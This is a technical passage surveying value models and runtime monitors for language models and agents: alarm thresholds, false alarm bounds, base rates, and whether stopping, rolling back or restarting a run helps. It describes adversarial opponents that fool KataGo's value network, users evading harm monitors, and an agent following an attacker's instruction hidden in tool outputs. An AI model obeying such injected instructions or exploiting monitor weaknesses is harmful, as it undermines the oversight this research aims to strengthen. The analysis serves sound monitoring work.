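Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model writes a sound step 90% of the time and a flawed one 10% of the time. If the sound step scores 0.8 and the flawed one scores 0.5, as it should, the probability of the flawed step falls to 0.6%. If the PRM overrates the flawed step by 0.4, that probability rises to 23%, whereas underrating it by 0.4 lowers the probability to 0.01%, which hardly matters in practice. The paper therefore prioritizes reducing false positives, meaning flawed steps that receive high scores.

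### Choosing the highest of many scores

A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate also favours overestimates, even if the policy never trains on the scores. Suppose a critic scores eight candidates whose true values are all 0.5, and each score is independently 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. The scores are right on average, but there is a 255/256 chance that at least one is 0.7, so the search almost always keeps a candidate whose score is 0.2 too high.

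Real candidates differ in quality, so the search still helps. Suppose there are 16 candidates with true values averaging 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10. If both follow a bell curve, the winner's score averages about 0.70 and its true value about 0.54. Choosing by score therefore raises the chance of success by about 4 percentage points, although the winner's score is about 20 points above the candidates' average true value. The more candidates the search compares, the more the winner's score tends to exceed its true value.

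This helps explain why the critic-guided search that Zainullina and colleagues used for software agents inflated the scores of runs that later failed. An operator who guides a run with a critic shouldn't treat the scores used to choose its steps as evidence that the run is going well. A few rollouts from the chosen prefix would give an independent check. A second value model would also help if its errors differ from the first one's, but two models trained on the same data may overrate the same text.

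### Confident errors in Go and robotics

Even a very accurate value model can give confident but wrong estimates on unfamiliar inputs. The Go program KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and its value network estimates the chance of winning from a board position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to defeat KataGo. This opponent, which human amateurs could beat, won 97% of its games against KataGo even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be much stronger than the best human players.

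During these defeats, KataGo typically predicted with more than 99% confidence that it would win for most of the game. Its forecast often fell sharply only one move before the decisive loss, too late to recover. An alarm based on this value would have been useless, although the same network judges ordinary games extremely well. The opponent's value network, which had trained on games like these, gave less confident forecasts that changed more gradually.

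KataGo's developers then started a small share of its training games from hand-written positions based on the opponent's strategy. The original opponent soon won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of games against a version of KataGo trained this way. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on such positions, nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a different network design. None withstood newly trained opponents. After the nine rounds, a new opponent won 81% of games against the defended program at a moderate search depth. Training that opponent took less than 5% as much computation as training the defended program.

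Refitting on known failures thus protected KataGo from those failures but not from variations on them. These opponents were trained to find its mistakes, and most language model users are not trying to do anything similar. The result is more relevant to harm monitors, because some users deliberately try to get past them.

Confident errors can also occur without anyone searching for them. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied robot world models, which predict the results of a proposed sequence of actions. They altered successful demonstrations partway through, for example by making the robot release an object too early, and then ran the altered actions in a simulator to see which failed.

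On one group of tasks, a released model scored 79% of the 484 failing sequences above 0.5, compared with only about 70% of the 1,196 altered sequences that still succeeded. Its AUROC was 0.50, the same as guessing. Most of the original demonstrations were in its developers' released data, so the model had probably been trained on the same scenes ending in success.

Xu and colleagues prove that if training data contain only one action for each situation, a model that ignores the action can fit the outcomes as well as one that uses it. A language model's critic can similarly learn only how hard each prompt is. Training on several attempts that branch from the same prefix prevents this, because the outcomes differ even though the prefix is the same.

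When the researchers retrained the model on altered sequences with verified outcomes, the share of failing sequences that it scored above 0.5 fell to 30–43% across four training runs. In the main run, the AUROC rose to 0.74, but the share of successful sequences that the model scored 0.5 or lower also rose, from 31% to 38%.

The kind of failure used for training also mattered. With 140 failures of each kind, training on altered demonstrations produced an average gap of 0.124 between the scores of successful and failing sequences, while training on new failures by the robot's own policy produced a gap of only 0.014. However, the test sequences were also altered demonstrations, which favoured the first kind of data. A monitor for a language model mostly has to detect the policy's own failures, so this comparison is not a reason to leave them out of its training data.

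Lower scores on failures do not by themselves show that refitting has worked. On another group of robot tasks, the refitted model scored 97.5% of failing sequences at or below 0.5, but it did the same for 99% of successful ones, and its AUROC was 0.49. An operator who tested this model only on failures would think it was an excellent monitor, but it would flag almost every run.

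## When should a value estimate raise an alarm?

To choose an alarm threshold, an operator needs data from past runs as well as simple arithmetic, because real value models make errors and each run gives them many chances to do so. With a perfect value model, the operator could choose the threshold by arithmetic alone and know in advance the maximum number of good runs it could falsely flag.

### The ideal case

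Let F be the exact chance that a run will end badly, given everything in the prefix. If the reward is 1 for a good end and 0 for a bad one, F is 1 − V, where V is the true value. Both F and V are martingales, meaning that each always equals its own average one token later.

Suppose the monitor stops a run as soon as F reaches a threshold a. The chance of a bad end is then at least a, so the share of stopped runs that would have ended badly is also at least a. With a = 0.8, at least four in five alarms are correct.

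The same reasoning limits the damage to good runs. Let p be the share of runs that would end badly without a monitor, and s the share that the monitor stops. The bad runs it stops make up at least a × s of all runs and at most p, so s is at most p/a. The good runs it stops make up at most (1 − a) × s. Dividing by the share of good runs, 1 − p, gives

false alarm rate ≤ (1 − a)p / (a(1 − p))

If 20% of runs end badly and a is 0.8, the monitor stops at most 0.04/0.64, or 6.25%, of the good runs. This limit is the same whether the monitor checks once or after each of ten thousand tokens.

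In the pen problem, where p is 0.36, a threshold of 0.75 stops the "six packs" runs, which include 15.6% of the good runs. The formula's upper bound is 18.75%.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, reach the same limit through hypothesis testing. Their statistic M is the factor by which the odds of failure have risen since the start:

M = [F / (1 − F)] / [p / (1 − p)]

Among runs that will succeed, M averages 1 at every step, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). With F = 0.8 and p = 0.2, M is 4/0.25 = 16, and the bound is again 1/16, or 6.25%. They also prove that, on runs that will fail, the logarithm of M grows at least as fast on average as that of any other valid statistic of this kind.

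### Why calibration at each check is not enough

A learned score can be perfectly calibrated at every check and still break this limit. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 runs ten times each, and 200 of the runs will end badly. At every check, 160 of the bad runs score 0.80. So do 40 of the 800 good runs, a different 40 each time. All the other runs score 0.05.

Of 1,000 runs, 200 score 0.80 at any one check, and 160 of those (80%) end badly. The other 800 score 0.05, and 40 of those (5%) end badly. But an alarm at 0.80 stops every run that ever reaches that score, so after ten checks it has stopped 160 bad runs and 400 good ones. Only 29% of the alarms are right, and half the good runs are lost. An exact forecast would guarantee that at most 6.25% of the good runs are lost.

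The score fails because it isn't a martingale. A good run that scores 0.80 always drops back to 0.05 at the next check, whereas an exact forecast would not fall predictably. Real errors are less regular, but a single brief error is enough to stop a run, and each extra check adds another chance for this to happen. A calibration chart that pools all prefixes won't show the problem.

Averaging the score over several tokens removes some of these brief errors. Sadhuka and colleagues instead train, for each step, a small classifier that estimates the chance of success from all the scores so far. In the example, the classifier could separate the two groups at the second check, because only bad runs score 0.80 twice. They convert the estimate to M, but because it is still only an estimate, they choose the threshold from past runs instead of relying on 1/α.

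### Stopping when the fallback is worth more

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) bases the threshold on what the operator would do after stopping a run. The fallback might be a refusal, a stronger model or a person. Its worth, r, is measured on the same scale as the reward, and the rule stops a run when the run's value falls below r. If the fallback in the pen problem is worth 0.5, the rule stops the "six packs" runs and raises the average reward from 0.64 to 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.74.

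Their theorems assume that the monitor knows the exact value. Under the first theorem, for any policy, the rule earns at least as much on average as either never stopping or always using the fallback. It earns more than never stopping whenever the policy can reach a prefix with a value below r, because it replaces a continuation worth less than r with r.

The second theorem compares the rule with a single decision at a fixed token k. The rule is never worse than deciding at the prompt. Compared with a later decision, it can lose up to

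E[ (1 if the rule stops before k, otherwise 0) × max(0, value at k − r) ]

The "option value of waiting", as Davidov and colleagues call it, is the reward above the fallback that stopped runs would have recovered by token k. It is zero if runs with low values never recover.

Suppose the fallback is worth 0.50 and a run's value is 0.45. The next 200 tokens will show whether the run's approach works, and the value will then be either 0.90 or 0, with equal probability. The rule stops the run immediately, which yields 0.50. Waiting, and using the fallback only if the approach fails, averages 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70.

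In this model, waiting never lowers the expected reward, because the value has no drift and the fallback stays available at the same worth. The best time to decide would therefore be just before the end. Any reason to stop earlier must come from losses that the model leaves out, such as computing time used or harm done along the way. In the example, waiting is better unless these losses exceed 0.20 over the 200 tokens. For an agent, the fallback may also become worth less as the task goes on, if stopping leaves work half finished.

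The third theorem is that no other policy with the option to stop can do better if the original policy already earns the highest possible reward and there is no drift penalty. The assumption about reward is very strong, because such a policy would hardly need a monitor. It always writes the best ending still available, so with a 0-or-1 reward its value is 1 whenever a correct answer is still possible.

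The last theorem limits the gain over never stopping when the reward is 0 or 1 and there is no drift penalty:

gain ≤ α₁ × r + (α − α₁) × L

Here α is the share of runs the rule stops, α₁ is the share it stops before the first token, and L is the most that one token can change the value. A run stopped partway had a value of at least r one token earlier, so stopping it gains at most L. If r is 0.5, L is 0.05, and the rule stops 10% of runs at the prompt and 20% later, the gain is at most 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. When values change slowly, stopping at the first crossing therefore saves tokens but adds little reward.

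### What the probe achieved

Davidov and colleagues estimated the value with a two-layer probe on the model's final hidden states. They trained it with cross-entropy, using the final outcome as the label for every prefix, and tested it on two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. They chose thresholds that would stop a given share of runs instead of setting the worth of a fallback.

On OlympiadBench, a set of competition maths problems, Phi-3 answers 16% correctly. When the monitor stopped 90% of Phi-3's runs, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best method that read only the prompt and 33% for the best method that made one decision after 100 tokens. For Qwen, which answers 43% correctly, the monitor reached 91%, the best prompt-only method 69%, and the best single-decision method 75%.

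These are large improvements in the accuracy of the remaining answers, but they require losing many good runs. The last two columns of the table are approximate values calculated from the published rates.

| Model and test | Runs stopped | Accuracy of the rest | Right answers lost | Wrong answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, OlympiadBench | 90% | 64% | 60% | 96% |
| Qwen, OlympiadBench | 90% | 91% | 79% | 98% |
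| Phi-3, grade-school maths | 10% | 92% | 5% | 45% |
| Qwen, grade-school maths | 10% | 92% | 6% | 40% |

Some of the stopping is unavoidable. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of outputs that any method must withhold to lower the error rate from μ to a target t:

share withheld ≥ (μ − t) / (1 − t)

Lowering Phi-3's error rate from 84% to 36% requires withholding at least 75% of its answers. A perfect monitor could do that without withholding any correct answers. The probe withheld 90% of all answers, including more than half of the correct ones.

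The grade-school results are closer to what a monitor for a capable model would need. About half of the alarms were correct, and roughly one good answer in twenty was lost. The probe transferred well between the two sets of problems. On new data, the share of runs stopped was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average.

Checking every token may have an advantage over a single check simply because wrong solutions tend to be longer, which gives a noisy score more chances to fall below the threshold. This advantage would have little to do with finding errors, but it would still help a monitor as long as wrong answers remained longer in deployment.

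Davidov and colleagues also trained Qwen's probe to predict toxic text. Stopping 30% of runs left no toxic responses in the test. The best alternative, asking the model to assess itself, had to stop 60% for the same result. Monitoring with the probe saved fewer tokens than methods that stop runs at the prompt, but on average it stopped runs in the first half of the text.

### Setting the threshold from past runs

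Often an operator has no agreed worth for the fallback but does have a limit on false alarms. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a method called risk control to find a threshold that respects it. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below λ, so the false alarm rate is the chance that a safe output scores below λ at any step. They measure this rate on n past outputs that were safe and choose

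λ = the largest threshold for which [n / (n + 1)] × (share of safe outputs flagged) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the limit. With 99 safe outputs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most four of them. The operator therefore records the lowest score in each output and sets λ at the fifth lowest of these. Because each output contributes its worst score, the threshold already accounts for repeated checks, and it doesn't matter how successive scores depend on each other.

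This keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average over possible sets of past outputs, but an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too high. A stricter version replaces the measured rate with an upper confidence bound, so that the limit holds for all but a small share of such sets. With 100 safe cases and a 5% limit, the first method allows four false alarms, while the 95% confidence rule that Gao uses allows only one. Gao's rule needs at least 59 independent safe cases before it can set any threshold at 5%, and repeated attempts at the same task don't count as independent. With fewer cases, even a record with no false alarms is too little evidence that the true rate is within the limit.

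Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on maths solutions scored by a process reward model. The solutions came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. Both versions kept false alarms within their limits. So did E-valuator with a threshold set from past runs, but another version of E-valuator, which presumably uses the theoretical threshold, exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions.

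The quality of the score mattered more than the method for choosing the threshold. With false alarms limited to about 30% of correct solutions on Mistral, monitors that used the PRM's score caught over 90% of wrong solutions. Monitors that instead used the model's lowest token probability in each step caught around 50%, while random alarms would catch 30%. Token probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain, but a monitor that loses 30% of correct solutions and misses half of the wrong ones has few uses.

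On average, the simple threshold raised its correct alarms about halfway through a solution, and E-valuator raised them later. These averages include only the wrong solutions that each monitor caught. E-valuator caught more of them, and the evidence of error in the additional ones may have appeared late, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference in speed.

For harmful text, the results again depended on which score was used. On single responses, a detector trained on the same dataset caught nearly all the harmful ones. On conversations in which people tried to provoke a model, Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, caught fewer than 80% even at the loosest limits.

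All these guarantees require past outputs that resemble the new ones and come in the same mix, so they no longer hold if the policy or the prompts drift. In a study of finished outputs, Kotte used a fixed threshold to decide which answers to withhold, aiming to keep the error rate of the rest below a target. When the threshold was set on one dataset and applied to another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each answer didn't reduce that number at any of the seven adjustment speeds tested.

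### When harm is rare

Even when a monitor has a low false alarm rate, nearly all of its alarms can be false if harmful outputs are rare. Suppose 100 of a million outputs are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of them while flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

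Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are right. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right on real traffic, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Showing with 95% confidence that a threshold meets that limit takes at least 33,000 independent harmless outputs.

Whether the original monitor is useful depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person reads every flagged output, they will read about 112 for each harmful one they find. If the alarm blocks the output, the operator has to weigh the harm of blocking harmless outputs against the harm of letting harmful ones through. Suppose letting a harmful output through is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Blocking then does more good than harm when the chance that an output is harmful is above 1/1,001, or about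 0.1%. Here, 0.9% of flagged outputs are harmful. Blocking all of them would stop 90 harmful outputs and 9,999 harmless ones, which prevents about nine times as much harm as it causes.

Running a second check on a flagged output is less disruptive than blocking it. If another classifier catches 90% of the harmful outputs passed to it and flags 1% of the harmless ones, it leaves 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. These figures assume the two classifiers make independent mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same harmless chemistry questions, the second check removes fewer false alarms.

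### Good ranking without usable alarms

The pen problem had a respectable AUROC but no usable threshold when false alarms were limited to 5%, and the same can happen with a higher AUROC. Suppose 8% of good runs score as more suspicious than every bad run, and the other 92% score as less suspicious than every bad run. The AUROC is then 0.92, but no threshold with a false alarm rate below 8% catches any bad runs.

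Gao found a similar result with a real monitor. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read tool outputs containing an instruction hidden by an attacker, and a probe on the agent's hidden states predicted whether the agent would follow the instruction. The agent attempted each case ten times. One version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.92 across attempts, but with a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms per case, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction at least once. It also raised no false alarms, so the threshold was too high for the new cases.

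Other versions flagged too many safe cases instead. Thresholds meant to flag 10% of safe cases flagged 18.7% with one monitor and 20% with another. Gao calculates that a rate as high as 18.7% would have had a probability of about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. The two sets of cases therefore probably differed, even though the agent, the attack and the code were the same. The test was small, with 38 positive cases, two fewer than Gao had required in advance.

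In another of Gao's tests, a monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.96 and caught 64% of them under a 5% limit on false alarms. Its actual false alarm rate was only 0.7%, because the small calibration set called for a cautious threshold. A web-browsing benchmark had only 23 independent safe cases, too few to set a threshold for a 5% or 10% limit, so the monitor could not raise any alarms.

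Training a probe for the range of false alarm rates that matters can help, but not reliably. Gao trained a probe to predict refusals by optimising its ranking only at false alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5% setting did worse than the original probe.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, found the same gap in monitors for agents. They trained small networks on records of agents' actions to predict whether a run would fail within the next three steps. They measured ranking by average precision, the share of flags that are correct, averaged over thresholds. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, the monitor scored 0.90, while guessing would score 0.36. Yet with a 10% limit on false alarms, it flagged only 28.7% of failed runs, and 0.7%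 before the final steps it was trained to recognise.

WebArena's low success rate may explain much of this. Only 7.9% of the runs succeeded, so a monitor that had learned only to detect when a run was about to end would flag every run, including the successful ones, and still be right about 92% of the time. On TerminalBench, where agents work in a computer terminal, the average precision was 0.56, but the monitor flagged 96.5% of failures and 17.8% before the final steps.

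A revised version of the study adds more WebArena runs and a second kind of monitor, a value model trained to predict failure at any later point. The table compares the two kinds at thresholds meant to flag 10% of successful runs. "Time left" is the average share of a failed run remaining when the alarm sounds, with missed failures counted as zero.

| Benchmark | Failures caught, three-step monitor | Time left | Failures caught, value model | Time left |
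|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51.4% | 3.5% | 65.7% | 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 99.7% | 16.5% | 87.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench (coding) | 74.1% | 5.9% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench | 96.4% | 22.4% | 87.9% | 62.3% |

Predicting the final outcome gave far earlier alarms but missed some failures on three of the four benchmarks. The early alarms are encouraging for value models, but the test made early prediction easier than it might be in use. Every task in the test also appeared in training, and the runs came from 39 language models of varying ability. As with critics and probes, a monitor could do well early on just by recognising a hard task or, in this case, a weak model. On τ²-Bench, the actual false alarm rate was also above 10% in every repetition, though all the repetitions used the same calibration runs, so this could be due to one unlucky sample.

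### Measuring false alarms in use

Letting a random share of flagged runs finish helps with refitting and shows whether the threshold still works. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, did this while learning from games against itself. To save computing time, it resigned games that were clearly lost according to its value estimate, but it played a random 10% of games to the end without resigning. These games showed how often it won after reaching the resignation threshold, and it adjusted the threshold automatically to keep such false positives below 5%.

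About 2,500 of the 25,000 games in each round of training ran without resignation, so the threshold could be adjusted as the program improved. These games also kept examples of late recoveries in the training data.

Language model operators can copy the method most easily where a program can check the outcome, as in maths or coding. To measure false alarms about harmful text, they can let the model finish a random share of flagged outputs without showing them to the user, then grade the finished text. To do the same for an agent, they would need a copy of the agent's environment where deleting files or sending messages affects nothing outside the copy.

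## Does acting on the alarm improve the outcome?

An alarm affects the outcome only through what the operator's software does next. Any response can help a failing run but can also spoil one that would have ended well.

| Response | If the alarm is right | If the alarm is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Saves the remaining computation | Loses a good result |
| Restart from the beginning | Gives the task a fresh attempt | Repeats finished work, and the new attempt may fail |
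| Roll back one or more steps | Removes a mistake, if the software can restore the earlier state | Removes sound work |
| Warn the model | May prompt a correction | May lead the model to abandon a right answer |
| Resample the next action | May replace a bad action | Costs extra sampling and may replace a good action |
| Call a stronger checker | Confirms the problem before anything else happens | Costs time and money, but the run survives if the checker disagrees |

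### Recoveries and disruptions

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measure these effects by running each task twice, once with the agent alone and once with a critic that can intervene. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone. The intervention recovers a share r of those failures and disrupts a share d of the successes. Recoveries then make up p × r of all tasks and disruptions make up (1 − p) × d, so

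change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive when p is greater than d / (r + d). An agent that seldom fails is less likely to meet this condition, because intervening can recover only a few failures but could disrupt many successes.

The recovery and disruption rates depend on both the monitor and the agent. The recovery rate is the share of failures that the monitor flags, multiplied by the chance that the intervention rescues a flagged failure. The disruption rate is the false alarm rate multiplied by the chance that the intervention ruins a flagged success. A more accurate monitor flags more failures and fewer successes, but it can't make the agent better at recovering after an intervention.

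Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating r and d on 50 to 100 tasks before deploying a monitor. They did this with an agent built on Qwen-3-8B in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. The agent alone failed 89% of the time, and the intervention had a recovery rate of 0.12 and a disruption rate of 0.56. The break-even failure rate is 0.56 / 0.68, or 0.82, so the intervention should help:

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045

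That is a gain of 4.5 percentage points. On the pilot's own data, the test shows only that recoveries outnumbered disruptions. It becomes a prediction when the operator applies the result to new tasks, and the estimates can be imprecise. The published rates fit 150 runs with 16 successes, nine of which the intervention disrupted. With so few successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be from about 0.33 to 0.77.

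Some of the successes counted in the 0.56 disruption rate could have been lost by chance rather than because of the critic. If every task had the same 11% chance of success, rerunning the agent without the critic would fail on 89% of the tasks that had succeeded and succeed on 11% of those that had failed. These chance losses and gains cancel on average, so the net change is easier to interpret than the disruption or recovery rate alone.

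### An accurate critic that lowered success

The critic in these experiments was a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' runs on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and GAIA, a set of research and tool-use tasks. Each step was labelled with the final outcome of its run. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on steps from held-out tasks.

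When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 0.6, the software either undid the latest action and let the agent retry, or kept the action and added a warning that it might lead to failure. It could intervene up to three times per run. Testing both methods with and without calibration of the critic's scores gave four variants. The table compares each agent's success rate without intervention to its rate with the best variant.

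| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

The same critic lowered MiniMax's score by about 26 points on HotPotQA and left GLM's unchanged. The only clear gain was 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld, although the critic had never trained on that benchmark. This gain is weak evidence, because it is the best result from four variants and is smaller than the 4-point effect the experiment could reliably detect. A high failure rate wasn't enough to make intervention worthwhile, since Qwen failed 81% of the GAIA tasks without the critic and did worse with it.

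A monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 can still interrupt many good runs. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen alone solved 58, yet 78 of the runs with the critic had at least three interventions, so these included at least 36 of the tasks Qwen could solve alone. The interventions recovered seven failures and disrupted 11 successes. At these rates, intervening would improve the overall result only if the agent alone failed more than 53% of tasks, and it failed 42%.

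An analysis of the disrupted runs found that every disruption came from an intervention in the first two steps, when the agent would already have answered correctly on its own. One question asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. Qwen had the right answer immediately, but the critic interrupted and Qwen began searching. The search led to more interruptions, and Qwen ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax, the share of HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3% to 46%.

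Changing the threshold didn't bring Qwen up to the 57% success rate it reached alone on HotPotQA. At six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, its success rate ranged from 43% to 54%. Allowing interventions only after the fifth step gave 53%, about as good as the best threshold, but the same delay removed the gain on ALFWorld. More detailed warnings raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its rate without the critic, and lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

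### Why a larger critic did not help

Vasudev and colleagues also trained critics with 14 billion parameters in four configurations. The best had an AUROC of 0.927, slightly below the small critic's 0.936, and the worst had 0.752. They attribute the lack of improvement to the limited variety of the training data, which came from two benchmarks. They didn't use the larger critics to intervene, so the experiment shows only that larger critics didn't predict better on this data.

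The results of intervening only on runs that the agent would otherwise fail give an estimate of the most that better prediction could achieve. The disruption rate is then zero, so the gain is p × r. For Qwen on HotPotQA, the gain was 7.7 points, which implies that the intervention recovered about 18% of the failures. This is the ceiling for this form of rollback, but a more helpful intervention could exceed it.

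The alternative was to let two runs finish and keep the better one. Always picking the better run gave higher upper bounds on performance for all three agents.

| Agent on HotPotQA | Alone | Perfectly targeted rollback | Perfect choice between two finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Choosing between two finished runs can't disrupt either of them, so a success in the first is still available if the second fails. But it requires a full second run and a way to recognise the better answer. When Vasudev and colleagues used the critic's scores to choose between runs with different outcomes, the critic picked the successful run in seven of 11 cases for GLM and two of eight for Qwen. The higher ceiling therefore doesn't show that this critic could have improved results by choosing between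 runs.

### Restarting a coding agent

A restart helps only if the new attempt is more likely to succeed than the one it replaces. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined this using 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents, including many repeated attempts at the same task. After 20,000 tokens, monitors using either simple counts of the agent's actions or a fine-tuned language model could not distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task, with a within-task AUROC of about 0.50. However, a predictor given only the success rate of other attempts at the task had an AUROC of 0.97 across tasks.

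A monitor that detects hard tasks will restart them, but the task is just as hard on the new attempt and less of the budget is left. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, a restart after 20,000 leaves 55,000. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed recorded runs under this limit and restarted those with below-median scores. Success fell from 46.2% to 41.5% for one combination of model and agent software, and from 28.7% to 20.7% for another. Letting the run continue gave more successes at lower cost in 216 of 224 combinations of setting, budget and threshold.

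In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave each restart a fresh budget and tried to preserve useful work from the interrupted run. The agent restarts without the earlier conversation, but it can inspect the earlier code edits and decide whether to apply them. The table shows the results for a 27-billion-parameter agent when the monitor's target false alarm rate was 25%. The counts are calculated from the published rates for 500 runs.

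| Response to the alarm | Failures recovered | Successes lost | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let every run continue | – | – | 66.6% |
| Restart from scratch | 23 of 114 flagged | 22 of 80 flagged | 66.8% |
| Restart with the edits available | 33 of 114 flagged | 7 of 80 flagged | 71.8% |

Restarting from scratch gained almost nothing, as one would expect if the monitor mainly recognised hard tasks. Making the edits available recovered 10 more failures and preserved 15 more of the successes that the monitor had wrongly interrupted, so most of the improvement came from reducing the harm done by false alarms. With the edits available, the agent used 44% more tokens than without the monitor, compared with 18% more when it restarted from scratch. Part of the increase came from letting the interrupted run finish its current edit.

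Wang and colleagues also tested a system in which Claude Sonnet 4 gives the agent written feedback during a run. The feedback raised a 9-billion-parameter agent's success by 4.2 points but lowered a 27-billion-parameter agent's by 3.2. The effect of the warnings on HotPotQA also depended on which agent received them.

### When stopping saves money

If the operator stops a run and doesn't replace it, the recovery rate is zero and the success rate can only fall. The benefit is the computation saved, which can be substantial for coding agents because failing runs tend to be long. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor for this purpose in *StopLoss*.

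The researchers divided finished runs into windows of up to three consecutive actions and their results. They labeled every window from a failed run "abort". They labeled windows from successful runs "continue", or "deliver" for the last two steps. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to predict the label from the window and the step number. The model's probability for "abort" estimates the chance that the run will fail, so the monitor is a value model whose training labels at each step come from the run's final outcome. In use, an ensemble of five such models checks the agent every three steps, starting at step 5, and the software stops the run when their average score reaches a threshold.

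On the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the monitor's AUROC at the fifth step was 0.64 for runs by GPT-5.6 Luna. The same ensemble scored 0.49 before training. These figures pool runs from different tasks, so some of the signal could again be task difficulty.

Liang and colleagues measure the benefit by cost per retained solve, which is total spending, including the monitor, divided by the number of tasks still solved. Let g be the share of the agent's computing cost that stopping avoids, m the monitor's cost as a share of the same total, and f the share of successes it stops. Then

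new cost per solve / old cost per solve = (1 − g + m) / (1 − f)

The cost per solve falls when g is greater than m + f. The table shows the main results, with separate rows for Claude Opus 5, which Liang and colleagues prompted to judge the same windows. AUROC here compares windows from runs that have spent similar amounts.

| Tasks and agent | Monitor | AUROC | Successes kept | Failures caught | Change in cost per solve |
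|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | 0.622 | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | 0.561 | 100% | 0% | +0.2% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.747 | 95.7% | 32.3% | +34.7% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | 0.614 | 72.2% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | 0.579 | 91.6% | 19.8% | −30.6% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.695 | 95.3% | 31.1% | −26.5% |

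On Verified with Luna, the monitor stopped six of 119 failures and three of 306 successes. Opus, used as a judge, predicted failure much better on Sonnet's runs. Stopping the runs it flagged saved 16% of the agent's cost, but its checks added 44.9%, which raised the total to 1.289 times the original. Because only 95.7% of successes were kept, the cost per success rose by 34.7%, as shown in the table. An operator could reduce the cost of the checks by calling the judge only after a small monitor raises an alarm.

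On SWE-bench Pro, where tasks are harder and runs cost more, Opus did save more than it cost. It also kept more successes and caught more failures than StopLoss at a similar saving. With Luna, StopLoss saved much more than on Verified, but it stopped 40 of 144 successful runs, when the threshold was meant to stop about 5%. Successful runs on Pro are longer and so undergo more checks, which may partly explain the excess.

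Judging the monitor by cost per solve assumes that a lost success is worth no more than the average cost of producing one. The monitor is worthwhile only if a solved task is worth less than (g − m) / f times that average cost. For Luna on Pro, this limit is about 1.6 times the average cost, based on the published figures. On Verified, where all 425 runs cost $28.44, the monitor saved about $1.55 and lost three solved tasks, so it would have been better to let every run finish if a working repair is worth more than about 50 cents to the operator.

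A monitor could also save money by stopping a run that has already succeeded. *Termination Lag* (2026) measures when a coding agent's repair first becomes correct, which sets an upper limit on this saving. Stopping at that point could also protect the result, because later edits sometimes undo a correct repair.

### Warning before recovery is impossible

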